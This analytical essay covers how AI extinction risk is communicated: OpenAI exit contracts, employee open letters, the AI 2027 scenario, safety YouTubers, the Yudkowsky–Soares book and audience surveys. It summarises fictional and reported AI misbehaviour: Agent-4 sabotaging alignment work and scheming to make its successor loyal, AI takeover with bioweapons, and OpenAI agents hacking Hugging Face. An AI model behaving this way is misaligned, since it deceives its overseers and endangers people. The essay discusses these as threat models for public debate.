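These studies show that scientists censor themselves when speaking could harm them, and can do so in ways outsiders would not notice, such as changing a word in an application. They don't measure how many AI researchers do the same. The scientists in Kempner's study feared for their grants and those in Nature's feared for their safety, while an AI researcher who mentions extinction over lunch mostly risks awkwardness. An AI researcher can also find another job much more easily. Both studies focused on people caught up in a controversy, so they are weak evidence about the average scientist.

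### Silence by contract

Some AI researchers kept quiet because they had signed a contract. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which was often worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left without signing. He said the equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

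Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers to take equity back. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

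In June 2024, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risks, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who go public after other channels fail. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not protect them, because those laws mostly cover illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

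Six of the 13 did not give their names, and four of these still worked at OpenAI. An agreement that people sign when they leave could not have stopped those four. They may have feared for their jobs or their standing with colleagues, and cancelling every exit agreement would not have removed those fears.

It therefore matters whether people stay silent because of a contract or because of embarrassment. A company can release people from a contract with one email, and a legislature can ban such contracts altogether, but neither can stop colleagues from mocking people who speak up. The contracts are also weaker evidence of hidden fears of extinction than they might seem. They covered criticism of any kind, including complaints about pay or bad management, so we can't assume that everyone who signed one was withholding a warning about AI.

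### A thousand signatures

Two years after six people withheld their names, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* under their own. It appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,171 signatures, and the next day Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 from workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI that automates AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing this progress.

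The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made their statement easier to sign than the 2023 pause letter. It was still much more specific than the one-sentence statement on extinction, and it named a problem that their own employers were creating.

John Schulman, a signatory and chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. The Center for AI Safety had given the same reason in 2023, so Schulman seems to have thought that people still didn't know how many of their colleagues agreed with them. The thousand people who signed may not have been hiding their fears until then.

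But several signatories described changing their minds rather than revealing a view they had always held. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer with three years' experience evaluating AI systems, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Stephanie Chan, also at Google, wrote that the technology had repeatedly surprised her. The statement also came after OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face, so some signatories may have become worried only that month and had no concerns to hide before then. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training its models.

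Speaking had also become much less risky. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. An engineer at Anthropic who signed was agreeing with her boss, and in some teams it may have been more awkward not to sign. The signatures are therefore equally consistent with the theory that fear had kept people quiet and the theory that some people sign whatever their boss signs.

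An anonymous survey of the same employees in 2024 and 2026 could have separated these explanations. If more of them had become willing to sign while their private estimates of the danger stayed the same, they had been holding back, but if their estimates had also risen, events had probably changed their minds. Without such a survey, the best evidence of long-held private fears is testimony such as Hinton's and Coxon's. The signatures mainly show that by July 2026 employees of leading labs could express this worry under their own names and expect to keep their jobs.

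## AI 2027: explaining the risk through a dated story

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 without agreeing not to criticise it. A year later he and four co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a story in which a company much like OpenAI loses control of its AI. The story goes month by month from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, when AI becomes better than people at everything. It then splits into two endings, and in one of them AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

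### Why they wrote a story

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who wrote much of AI 2027, explained the reasons for writing a scenario in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). He said that plenty of people thought an AI takeover could happen, but hardly anyone had worked out in detail what it would look like. A scenario would give people who disagreed a place to start. He also expected it to reach a wider audience, because a story feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and people are more likely to finish it.

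Kokotajlo had tried this before, in 2021, when he posted a forecast of AI progress up to 2026. It got many things wrong but did foresee American controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs. He had meant to continue the forecast until machines matched people, but he "chickened out", as he put it in *AI 2027*, the post announcing the new story. The post was published by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit he now runs.

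The AI 2027 team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 readers. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more fun to read.

*AI 2027* gives predictive accuracy as its goal, but making a story feel real is a different goal. Sun's interview *Daniel Kokotajlo* treats scenarios as a method of both truth-seeking and advocacy. The two can conflict because the details that hold a reader's attention are not always the most likely.

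### The story and its two endings

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its own AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without that help. In February 2027 China steals one of the models. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it make a year's progress every week.

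Agent-4 is misaligned because OpenBrain mostly trained it to succeed at difficult tasks and could check its honesty only in a few narrow areas. Elsewhere, the training rewarded claims that only looked honest as much as claims that were. Agent-4 ends up wanting to do research and gain influence, and sees the company's rules much as a chief executive sees red tape. The company has asked it to help design its successor. Instead of trying to escape, Agent-4 plans to make that successor loyal to itself.

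Researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4 and the copies get better at some alignment work, as if Agent-4 had been putting effort into doing the work badly. Somebody leaks their memo to the New York Times. A committee of company and government officials has to decide from circumstantial evidence whether to stop using Agent-4, while a Chinese competitor is two months behind.

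In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which becomes the trusted adviser of most senior officials. The economy booms, and the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty that secretly serves only their own interests. In mid-2030 the AI that now runs everything finds people in the way of its factories and releases a dozen biological weapons.

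In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the vote is instead 6–4 in favor of slowing down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory between copies of Agent-4, questions the copies separately and catches them contradicting one another. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds models that reason in readable English. Humanity gets cures, cheap energy and colonies in space, but a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AI, and AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee ever gives up that power.

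They don't recommend this ending either. Lifland said they had tried for some time to write a good outcome that didn't depend on solving alignment within two or three months, but could not make the international politics believable. An essay calling for a slowdown could have skipped that problem. In July 2026 the team returned to the problem with a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the scenario proposes a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, with development spread over perhaps a decade.

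### What a story can do that an argument can't

In 2019 Yann LeCun asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build a car without brakes. In AI 2027, the company OpenBrain has brakes in the form of monitors, honesty tests and, by August 2027, an emergency shutdown system, but six out of ten people vote not to use them because they are afraid of losing a race. The story doesn't depend on any of the six being stupid, though a reader may think they would have voted differently.

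The story also includes a reply to the quick objection that we can always turn the machine off. In December 2027 people probably still could, so Agent-5 mostly follows the rules and makes itself useful to everyone who might want to turn it off. Within a few months, losing it will feel to senior officials like losing their laptop and their best friend at once. The story uses characters to make Michael Nielsen's point about how hard it would be to turn off Facebook.

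Dates give critics something definite to dispute. In AI 2027, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, the best AI researchers in August and everyone at everything in December. Someone who finds this absurd can say which gap is too short. Forecasters at FutureSearch did so before publication. They adapted the scenario's models and concluded that automated coding would take longer because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention.

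AI 2027 offered prizes for rival scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed with the submissions because he had hoped for more work that built on the story. Most people who disagreed wrote criticism, which takes much less effort than writing another scenario.

### Who read it

In their introduction to a 2026 podcast episode about the sequel, Rodriguez and Cox wrote that millions had read *AI 2027*. They gave no source for the number, and it doesn't measure how many people reached either ending. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. Yoshua Bengio recommended it on its website.

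Kokotajlo had already been on Douthat's podcast, and on Dwarkesh Patel's, which is popular in the AI industry. He and Lifland also went on a podcast from Lawfare, a national security publication, where Kokotajlo complained that too few people were thinking about superintelligence through "actual concrete stories". In September 2026, Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's show during a week of heavy news coverage of AI risk. Lifland said the response to *AI 2027* was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

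A story is also easy to film. AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, retold *AI 2027* in a video that has had millions of views. *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) reports that the video cost about $126,000, including $75,200 for staff time, according to its presenter, Aric Floyd.

### Robert Miles and the price of a minute

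Robert Miles has been explaining AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. His videos explain one idea at a time, without a plot or a timeline. Abramovitch and Chen asked which channels were most cost-effective, and used the average Miles video as their standard of quality.

They multiplied the minutes people spent watching a channel by three scores: how valuable the audience is, how well the videos convey their message, and how much the scorer agrees with that message. They then divided the result by the cost. By this measure, they estimated that good channels yield 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, they estimated that promoting existing videos on YouTube yields about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and that a Super Bowl advertisement yields 24 after adjusting for its American audience.

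Most of Miles's high rating comes from the scores. People had watched about 31.6 million minutes of his videos, which Abramovitch and Chen guessed had cost $1 million to make, or about 32 minutes per dollar. They gave his audience a score of 12, against 4 for Rational Animations, a channel that makes polished cartoons on similar subjects. They had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone named Miles first. But they ran into around 46 of the 50 at Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, and at a local social evening. The poll shows that Miles is well known among people already in those circles, but it is weak evidence of his effect on anyone else.

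The raw data were also questionable. Michaël Trazzi, who runs a channel on the list, complained that they had undercounted viewing time on his TikTok clips by a factor of ten. He also doubted their usual assumption that viewers watch a third of each video, since viewers of his most popular podcasts watched about 12%. Abramovitch replied that he had asked for the figures and had to estimate the ones he didn't get.

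Counting minutes also favours long videos. A two-minute introduction seen by 100 million people earns 200 million minutes, while an hour-long lecture seen by four million earns 240 million, so the lecture scores higher. One commenter preferred the introduction, which seems right for public understanding. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* proposes counting how many viewers go on to do something, such as apply for a job in the field. Mox has published its own figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, but did so while recruiting for a paid fellowship for video makers.

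None of these estimates measures what viewers understood, or whether they still believed it a month later. The best evidence of Miles's influence on viewers may be anecdotal. Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos.

### Why a vivid story seems likelier than it is

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to picture but less likely to be true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked a group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would break off. The second group gave higher estimates, although the two events together can't be more likely than a break in relations alone.

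*AI 2027* is full of such details. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a misaligned AI will one day take control from people, and then adds some of them to that prediction.

| What happens | Chance, given the rows above | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI takes control | 20% | 20% |
| Its goals are the ones in the story | 15% | 3% |
| It kills nearly everyone | 50% | 1.5% |
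| It uses biological weapons | 20% | 0.3% |
| It does so in 2030 | 10% | 0.03% |

Two of these numbers are close to the authors' own. Lifland recalled giving the story's version of the AI's goals a 10% or 20% chance. He said many of the authors put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone near 50%, though his own estimate was lower. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out that September, were much surer that it would. The other numbers are made up. By the last row, the reader can imagine the drones hunting for survivors, but the probability has fallen from one in five to about one in 3,300.

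A critic can make the opposite mistake of dismissing the warning because some detail is far-fetched. The 20% in the first row doesn't depend on the rows below it. If China never steals the model, or the AI prefers to keep people alive in a reserve, people have still lost control. In the five-step argument for AI risk, by contrast, the conclusion depends on every step.

Lifland accepts that each detail is unlikely, but points out that leaving such details out can also make a forecast unrealistic. If there is a 3% chance each month of something very strange happening, the best guess for any given month is that nothing will. But over three years the chance of at least one such event is about 67%, so a story that picks the most likely outcome for each of the 36 months would probably be wrong. He thinks *AI 2027* may have been too normal, although stranger events would have given critics more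 to attack.

The second ending was partly meant to stop readers from thinking the authors were certain of the first. It probably helped, but readers still see only two of many possible futures. Inference Magazine's review recommends reading *AI 2027* both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to convert readers to its authors' beliefs. That seems right, though it is harder than reading it as only one of these.

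### The trouble with the forecasting model

AI 2027 included numerical forecasts alongside the story. The most criticised one predicted when AI would become a superhuman coder. It relied on research by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on the length of the coding tasks AI can complete. Length here means the time a skilled person would need to do the task. It had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. AI 2027 suggested that the doublings might keep getting faster.

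Small assumptions about how the doubling time changes make an enormous difference. Suppose the length of tasks an AI can complete doubles in the next four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ... months, for a total of 40 months. After that the AI can complete tasks of any length, whether it started with tasks of a minute or a day. If every doubling takes four months instead, the length keeps growing but always has a limit.

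A pseudonymous critic, titotal, published a long attack on the model. Lifland accepted some of the technical points and changed the model, but thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting in general. The authors also found that they had drawn one of their main graphs incorrectly. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from the length of tasks had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what task length corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite length does. The three authors now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

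But the 2027 date didn't come from the model. Lifland explained that it was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing in early 2024, and that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. The coding forecast came later and mainly set out their reasoning. So titotal's criticisms damage the story less than they seem to, but only because the story depended on the model less than a reader would have assumed.

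### Crying wolf

In 2023, when the open letters on AI were in the news, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that the warnings had succeeded too early. The writer shared the concern about extinction but thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. The writer feared that by 2028 people would have seen AI's benefits and some ordinary harms, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. Politicians who had been embarrassed once might then refuse to listen again just when the danger was greatest. The writer advised advocates to say clearly that nobody knows the date, and to stay on good terms with researchers who study present harms, because in five years those researchers might seem to have been right.

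Some readers replied that AI would be so impressive by then that nobody would think the worriers had been foolish. Another answered that they would look foolish precisely because the technology was impressive and seemed harmless. *AI 2027* seems to support the second view. In its race ending, by 2028 people who warn about AI have become "the butt of jokes" because none of the disasters they predicted has happened, and Agent-5 is charming enough to win many of them over. This is plausible, but it also means that a peaceful 2028 could disprove only the scenario's claims about the AI's abilities, not those about its intentions.

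AI 2027 put a year in its title despite the advice about dates. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches people at nearly everything was 2028. Lifland admits that the title helped fix attention on the year more than they had expected, though he thinks many readers rightly learned that such AI could arrive soon. The authors added a note about this to the front page in November 2025. In January 2026 they published a post, archived by Longterm Wiki, correcting press reports about how their forecasts had changed.

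By then those forecasts had slipped. Kokotajlo's median for the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones was late 2029. That April, he brought it forward to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed AI development.

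Forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes. But casual news readers will have heard that the date was 2027, then that it wasn't, and then that it was. The authors have also staked their reputation on 2027 twice, so if the predicted events don't happen that year, the false-alarm problem will be worse than if they hadn't returned to that date.

### How the early predictions turned out

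The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). On the measurable predictions, progress was roughly 65% as fast as in the story. The project had predicted that AI would score 85% on a standard test of fixing software by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The leading company in the story was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real gap was two months at most.

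People tend to grade their own work generously, so outside checks are more reliable. In April 2026 the *AI 2027 tracker* judged 27 of 53 predictions to be confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four to be behind. The rest were still emerging or too early to test. The tracker also noted that some of the risks in the story were appearing before the AI abilities that were supposed to cause them. FutureSearch's forecasters, who had found the scenario far-fetched in 2025, wrote a year later that many of its predictions looked "scarily close" to reality.

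By November, Lifland and colleagues thought reality had moved ahead of the scenario on one important measure, AI's effect on AI research. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's effect was five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, so the five-month estimate could easily be wrong.

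MIT Technology Review checked the story itself that December. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026), the story was largely right about the leading companies' revenue, data centre spending, electricity use, coding and hacking, but its social, economic and regulatory forecasts had "missed badly". The linguist Emily Bender called the story "Big Tech fan fiction", and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction, not science.

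Bender and Marcus look wrong about the first two years of the story, in which AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power and test scores. AI 2027 says its forecast is much less grounded after 2026. Nobody can yet test the chapters in which an AI deceives its makers and a committee has to decide what to do. Those chapters depend on how officials, companies and voters react to AI, which AI 2027 has so far predicted worst.

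## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: a blunt message and its audiences

Many people who worried about AI used to think that warning the public bluntly would backfire. The 2022 forum post *Alignment is hard. Communicating that, might be harder* described a scenario in which people who misunderstood the warning would form Luddite movements to save their jobs or prepare to fight robots, and even people who understood it might cause chaos. One reader found this patronising and pointed out that climate change isn't obvious at first either, yet most of the public now understands it reasonably well. Another replied that climate change was a worrying precedent, because it had become a party issue and about half of American politicians now more or less had to oppose action on it.

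Several people advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to protect its credibility by being more diplomatic, staying close to opinions that politicians already found respectable, and not sounding weird. MIRI (2024) rejected this advice in its communications strategy. It thought that many other organisations were already being diplomatic, often with staff who privately agreed with MIRI, and that audiences were tired of politicians' evasions. Most importantly, it wanted governments to halt frontier AI development worldwide, and it didn't believe a watered-down argument would persuade them to do something so drastic.

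The strategy included plans for a short book for general readers, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote. Yudkowsky founded MIRI under another name in 2000 to build a superintelligence, but soon became more concerned about the dangers. Soares is MIRI's president. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out on 16 September 2025.

### Soares's case for bluntness

That summer, while the book was on pre-order, Soares explained his thinking in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He believes listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed and treat an opinion as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AI might help Iranians build nuclear material. The official replied that they were more worried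 about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

Soares also offered the book's endorsements as evidence. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals: five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most of the AI workers and elected officials they asked declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. The endorsements show that a plain prediction of human extinction can get a respectful hearing from serious people, but not that a milder book would have done worse. The silence from Congress suggests that politicians still saw some risk in agreeing openly.

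Soares and a friend disagreed about what to learn from SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and ask for tougher rules. The friend, who had helped draft the bill, thought the veto proved Soares wrong, since a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary industry regulation, because people who expected everyone to die would not ask companies for annual reports. He admits that both took the veto as support for what they already believed.

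### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares argue roughly as follows:

1. Companies are trying to build AI that is more capable than people. They grow their systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and they don't understand the result.
2. Training a system towards a target doesn't make it want that target. Natural selection favoured people who had many children, and people went on to invent contraception.
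3. A superintelligence would therefore have strange goals, and a world full of flourishing people would almost certainly not be the most efficient way to achieve them.
4. It would win any conflict with us, probably by using technology that we didn't know was possible, much as the Aztecs had never seen guns.
5. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one to try again.
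6. Governments should therefore agree to stop AI progress, probably for decades.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the second and third steps with Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep its users chatting. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and makes them chat all day. In a slightly more complicated version, it prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills the people and replaces them. Mink is similar to the Twitter feed that promoted whatever people would engage with, but more capable.

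The sixth step in the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a policy proposal as blunt as the title. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international authority to monitor anyone who owns more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. For comparison, the largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips. They would also ban the publication of research that makes AI more efficient. If a country refused to comply, they would have other countries bomb its data centres, even if it threatened nuclear war in reply.

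A favourable *Book Review* on LessWrong explains that the title's claim applies to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques, under anything like present conditions. The reviewer agreed, but would have added "probably" before "dies". That would change the claim considerably, because to be 95% sure that everyone dies, a listener would have to be about 99% sure of each of the first five steps, given the steps before it.

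### Friendly reviewers with complaints

Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, estimates the danger at below 25%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025), he guessed that MIRI's estimate was between 95% and 99%. He still called the book impressive and said he would recommend it to ordinary people. The reviewer for Transformer's *Book Review* (2025) also wanted the warning to succeed, but found the prose "unbearably smug" and thought it failed to project competence. One commenter replied that the book was quite readable. Readers also disagreed about how clear the book was. One reviewer wanted a simple statement of Yudkowsky's case and mostly got one (*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*), while another hoped for a clear account of why experts are worried and was disappointed (*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

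Alexander and the Transformer reviewer both objected to the passages about bombing data centres. Arms control agreements usually have some threat of force behind them, so Yudkowsky and Soares could have just said that theirs would work the same way. Alexander pointed out that hostile critics love to quote this part of the plan. He also disliked the book's story about an AI called Sable, which becomes dangerous during a single test, steals cryptocurrency and releases a virus that gives people cancer. He thought each twist gave readers another chance to decide that the whole thing sounded crazy.

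The most serious criticism was of the book's certainty. Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), shares the general worry about superintelligence but thinks the book's confidence depends on AI jumping suddenly from less capable than people to far more capable, a premise that Yudkowsky and Soares barely mention. If progress is gradual, people can study weaker systems, catch them misbehaving and try again, so the fifth step fails. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't need a sudden jump.

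Collier seems to be right that the fifth step needs more defence. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, people noticed and OpenAI paused training, so engineers have at least one alarming failure to learn from. Yudkowsky could answer that we learn little about a system strong enough to win by defeating one that is too weak. That may be true, but he needs to argue for it, because most researchers in the field hope that lessons from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones.

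The Transformer reviewer had a related doubt about the third step, pointing out that monkeys still exist even though human goals are strange from their point of view. A commenter replied that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species, mostly because people want timber and farmland. This is a good answer to anyone reassured by the monkeys' survival, but it doesn't show that everyone would die.

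Jakub Kraus reached a similar verdict that December in his Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025) argued that the only question that matters about such a book is whether its central claim is correct. That is the right question for a reader, but for someone deciding how to warn the public, it also matters whether people who hear the claim believe it.

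These reviews also show that a person can be blunt without being certain. Alexander could say "I think there's a one in five chance that AI kills everyone" as bluntly as Soares says that it will. Soares advises people to say what they believe, and he concedes that apparent arrogance or overconfidence can cause a backlash. Someone with Alexander's beliefs who followed this advice would describe extinction as a risk rather than a certainty.

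Alexander noticed that the moderates and MIRI each believe, "coincidentally", that stating their honest opinion is also better public relations, though at most one of them can be right about any given audience.

### An evening at Harvard

By the following spring, the book had not made extinction a regular topic of conversation. According to the 24 March 2026 page for *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy podcast episode with Soares, people had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

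Two weeks earlier, Soares had spoken about the book at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, moderated the event. He and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35, raising objections he had collected beforehand, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

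About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

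The median overstates the change. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. The average shift was largest among people who had heard only a little about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
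| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the subject before. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. If each of those two was equally likely to move up or down, both would move down a quarter of the time, so this is very weak evidence that experts find Soares unconvincing. They may instead have already heard the arguments. In Field's survey, reading a short passage about AI risk didn't significantly change AI experts' opinions either.

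The newcomers' reaction is more interesting, but there are several reasons to be careful with it. People who spend an evening listening to the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unusual, and this audience's median before the talk was already ten times that of AI researchers in 2023. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. The answers were anonymous, but people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may still feel some pressure to agree with him. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and if some of them left because they were unimpressed, the results overstate the talk's effect. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, so we don't know whether the reaction lasted.

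Noah Wilson reported a similar result from a pilot study of 100 people who read a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. It seems fairly easy to worry people who are new to the subject, at least briefly. Neither study compared a blunt message with a milder one, so we don't know whether Soares would have moved more or fewer people at Harvard by saying "probably".

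### The Munk Debate

Nearly three years earlier, another audience had voted before and after hearing the arguments, and moved slightly the other way. On 22 June 2023, Munk Debates held a sold-out debate at Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall on whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute.

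At the start, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, and 92% said they might change their minds. At the end, 64% agreed and 36% disagreed. LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules because they had gained votes, although almost two-thirds of the audience still sided with their opponents. The technology blog Global Nerdy reported their gain as 4%, presumably because of rounding.

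According to Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), the voting system broke down during the second vote, so the organisers collected votes by email afterwards. They first gave the result as 61% and later corrected it to 64%. Nobody has said how many people replied. If 500 did, and they were a random sample of the audience, the margin of error would be about four points, which is larger than the change between the two votes.

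Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but that figure is the net change between the votes before and after the debate. Many more people may have switched in opposite directions. Suppose the debate left everyone a little confused, and one in ten people on each side changed their vote. The majority started with 67% of the vote, so it would lose 6.7 points and gain only 3.3 from the smaller side. It would end at 63.6%, which rounds to the actual result of 64%.

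Von Wendt, who says he is "heavily biased" towards Bengio and Tegmark, assumed the loss was real and looked for reasons. He thought Mitchell's complete dismissal of the risk made LeCun seem like the moderate, since LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible but expected people to keep it under control. Bengio and Tegmark held almost identical views. Their arguments were unfamiliar to most people, whereas everyone has heard the argument that people always fear new technology. Von Wendt suggested that next time Bengio should appear with someone like Yudkowsky, who would make him look moderate.

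Some people may simply have found LeCun and Mitchell more convincing. One commenter thought they had made the best points, and accused von Wendt and his readers of living in an echo chamber. Others thought Bengio and Tegmark had missed easy replies. When Mitchell said that a superintelligence would understand what people want, they could have answered that it might understand perfectly and not care.

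Bengio corrected von Wendt's summary in the comments. Von Wendt had written that Bengio put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%, but Bengio's range was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. If an attentive viewer on Bengio's side could confuse the two, many people in the hall probably did too.

The wording of the motion can't have helped. LeCun thought AI was about as likely to wipe us out as an asteroid, a chance Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Tegmark put the chance of AI doing so above 10%. Someone who thought it was 1% could reasonably have voted either way.

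The Toronto debate and the Harvard event differed in many ways, so their results are hard to compare. It may matter that Soares was answering a moderator's objections at Harvard, whereas the objections in Toronto came from two well-known scientists who believed them and could defend them. People who warn about AI will probably make smaller gains with an audience when someone on stage is arguing against them.

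### Does bluntness work?

Finding out whether blunt messages work better than moderate ones would require randomly assigning people to receive one or the other. Several recent tests come close, but most vary the subject of the warning rather than its bluntness.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and warnings about existential risk had the least. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate a story about extinction to their own lives. These results are the best evidence against leading with extinction. They don't conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on headlines, because people can worry about extinction without wanting to campaign about it.

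The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) adds an example from outside the laboratory. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, held its biggest protest in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre planned for a small town in Pennsylvania, and the project did not go ahead. The petition drew far more people, but signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a protest, and people readily oppose construction near their homes.

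MIRI can reasonably reply to this kind of evidence that people who campaign about jobs will get laws about jobs, and that people who campaign against a data centre may be content if the company builds it in the next county. Neither outcome would halt the development of superintelligence. Soares made the same complaint about SB 1047. A message can therefore do best in a test of mobilisation and still fail to achieve what MIRI wants, although a message that mobilises hardly anyone won't achieve it either.

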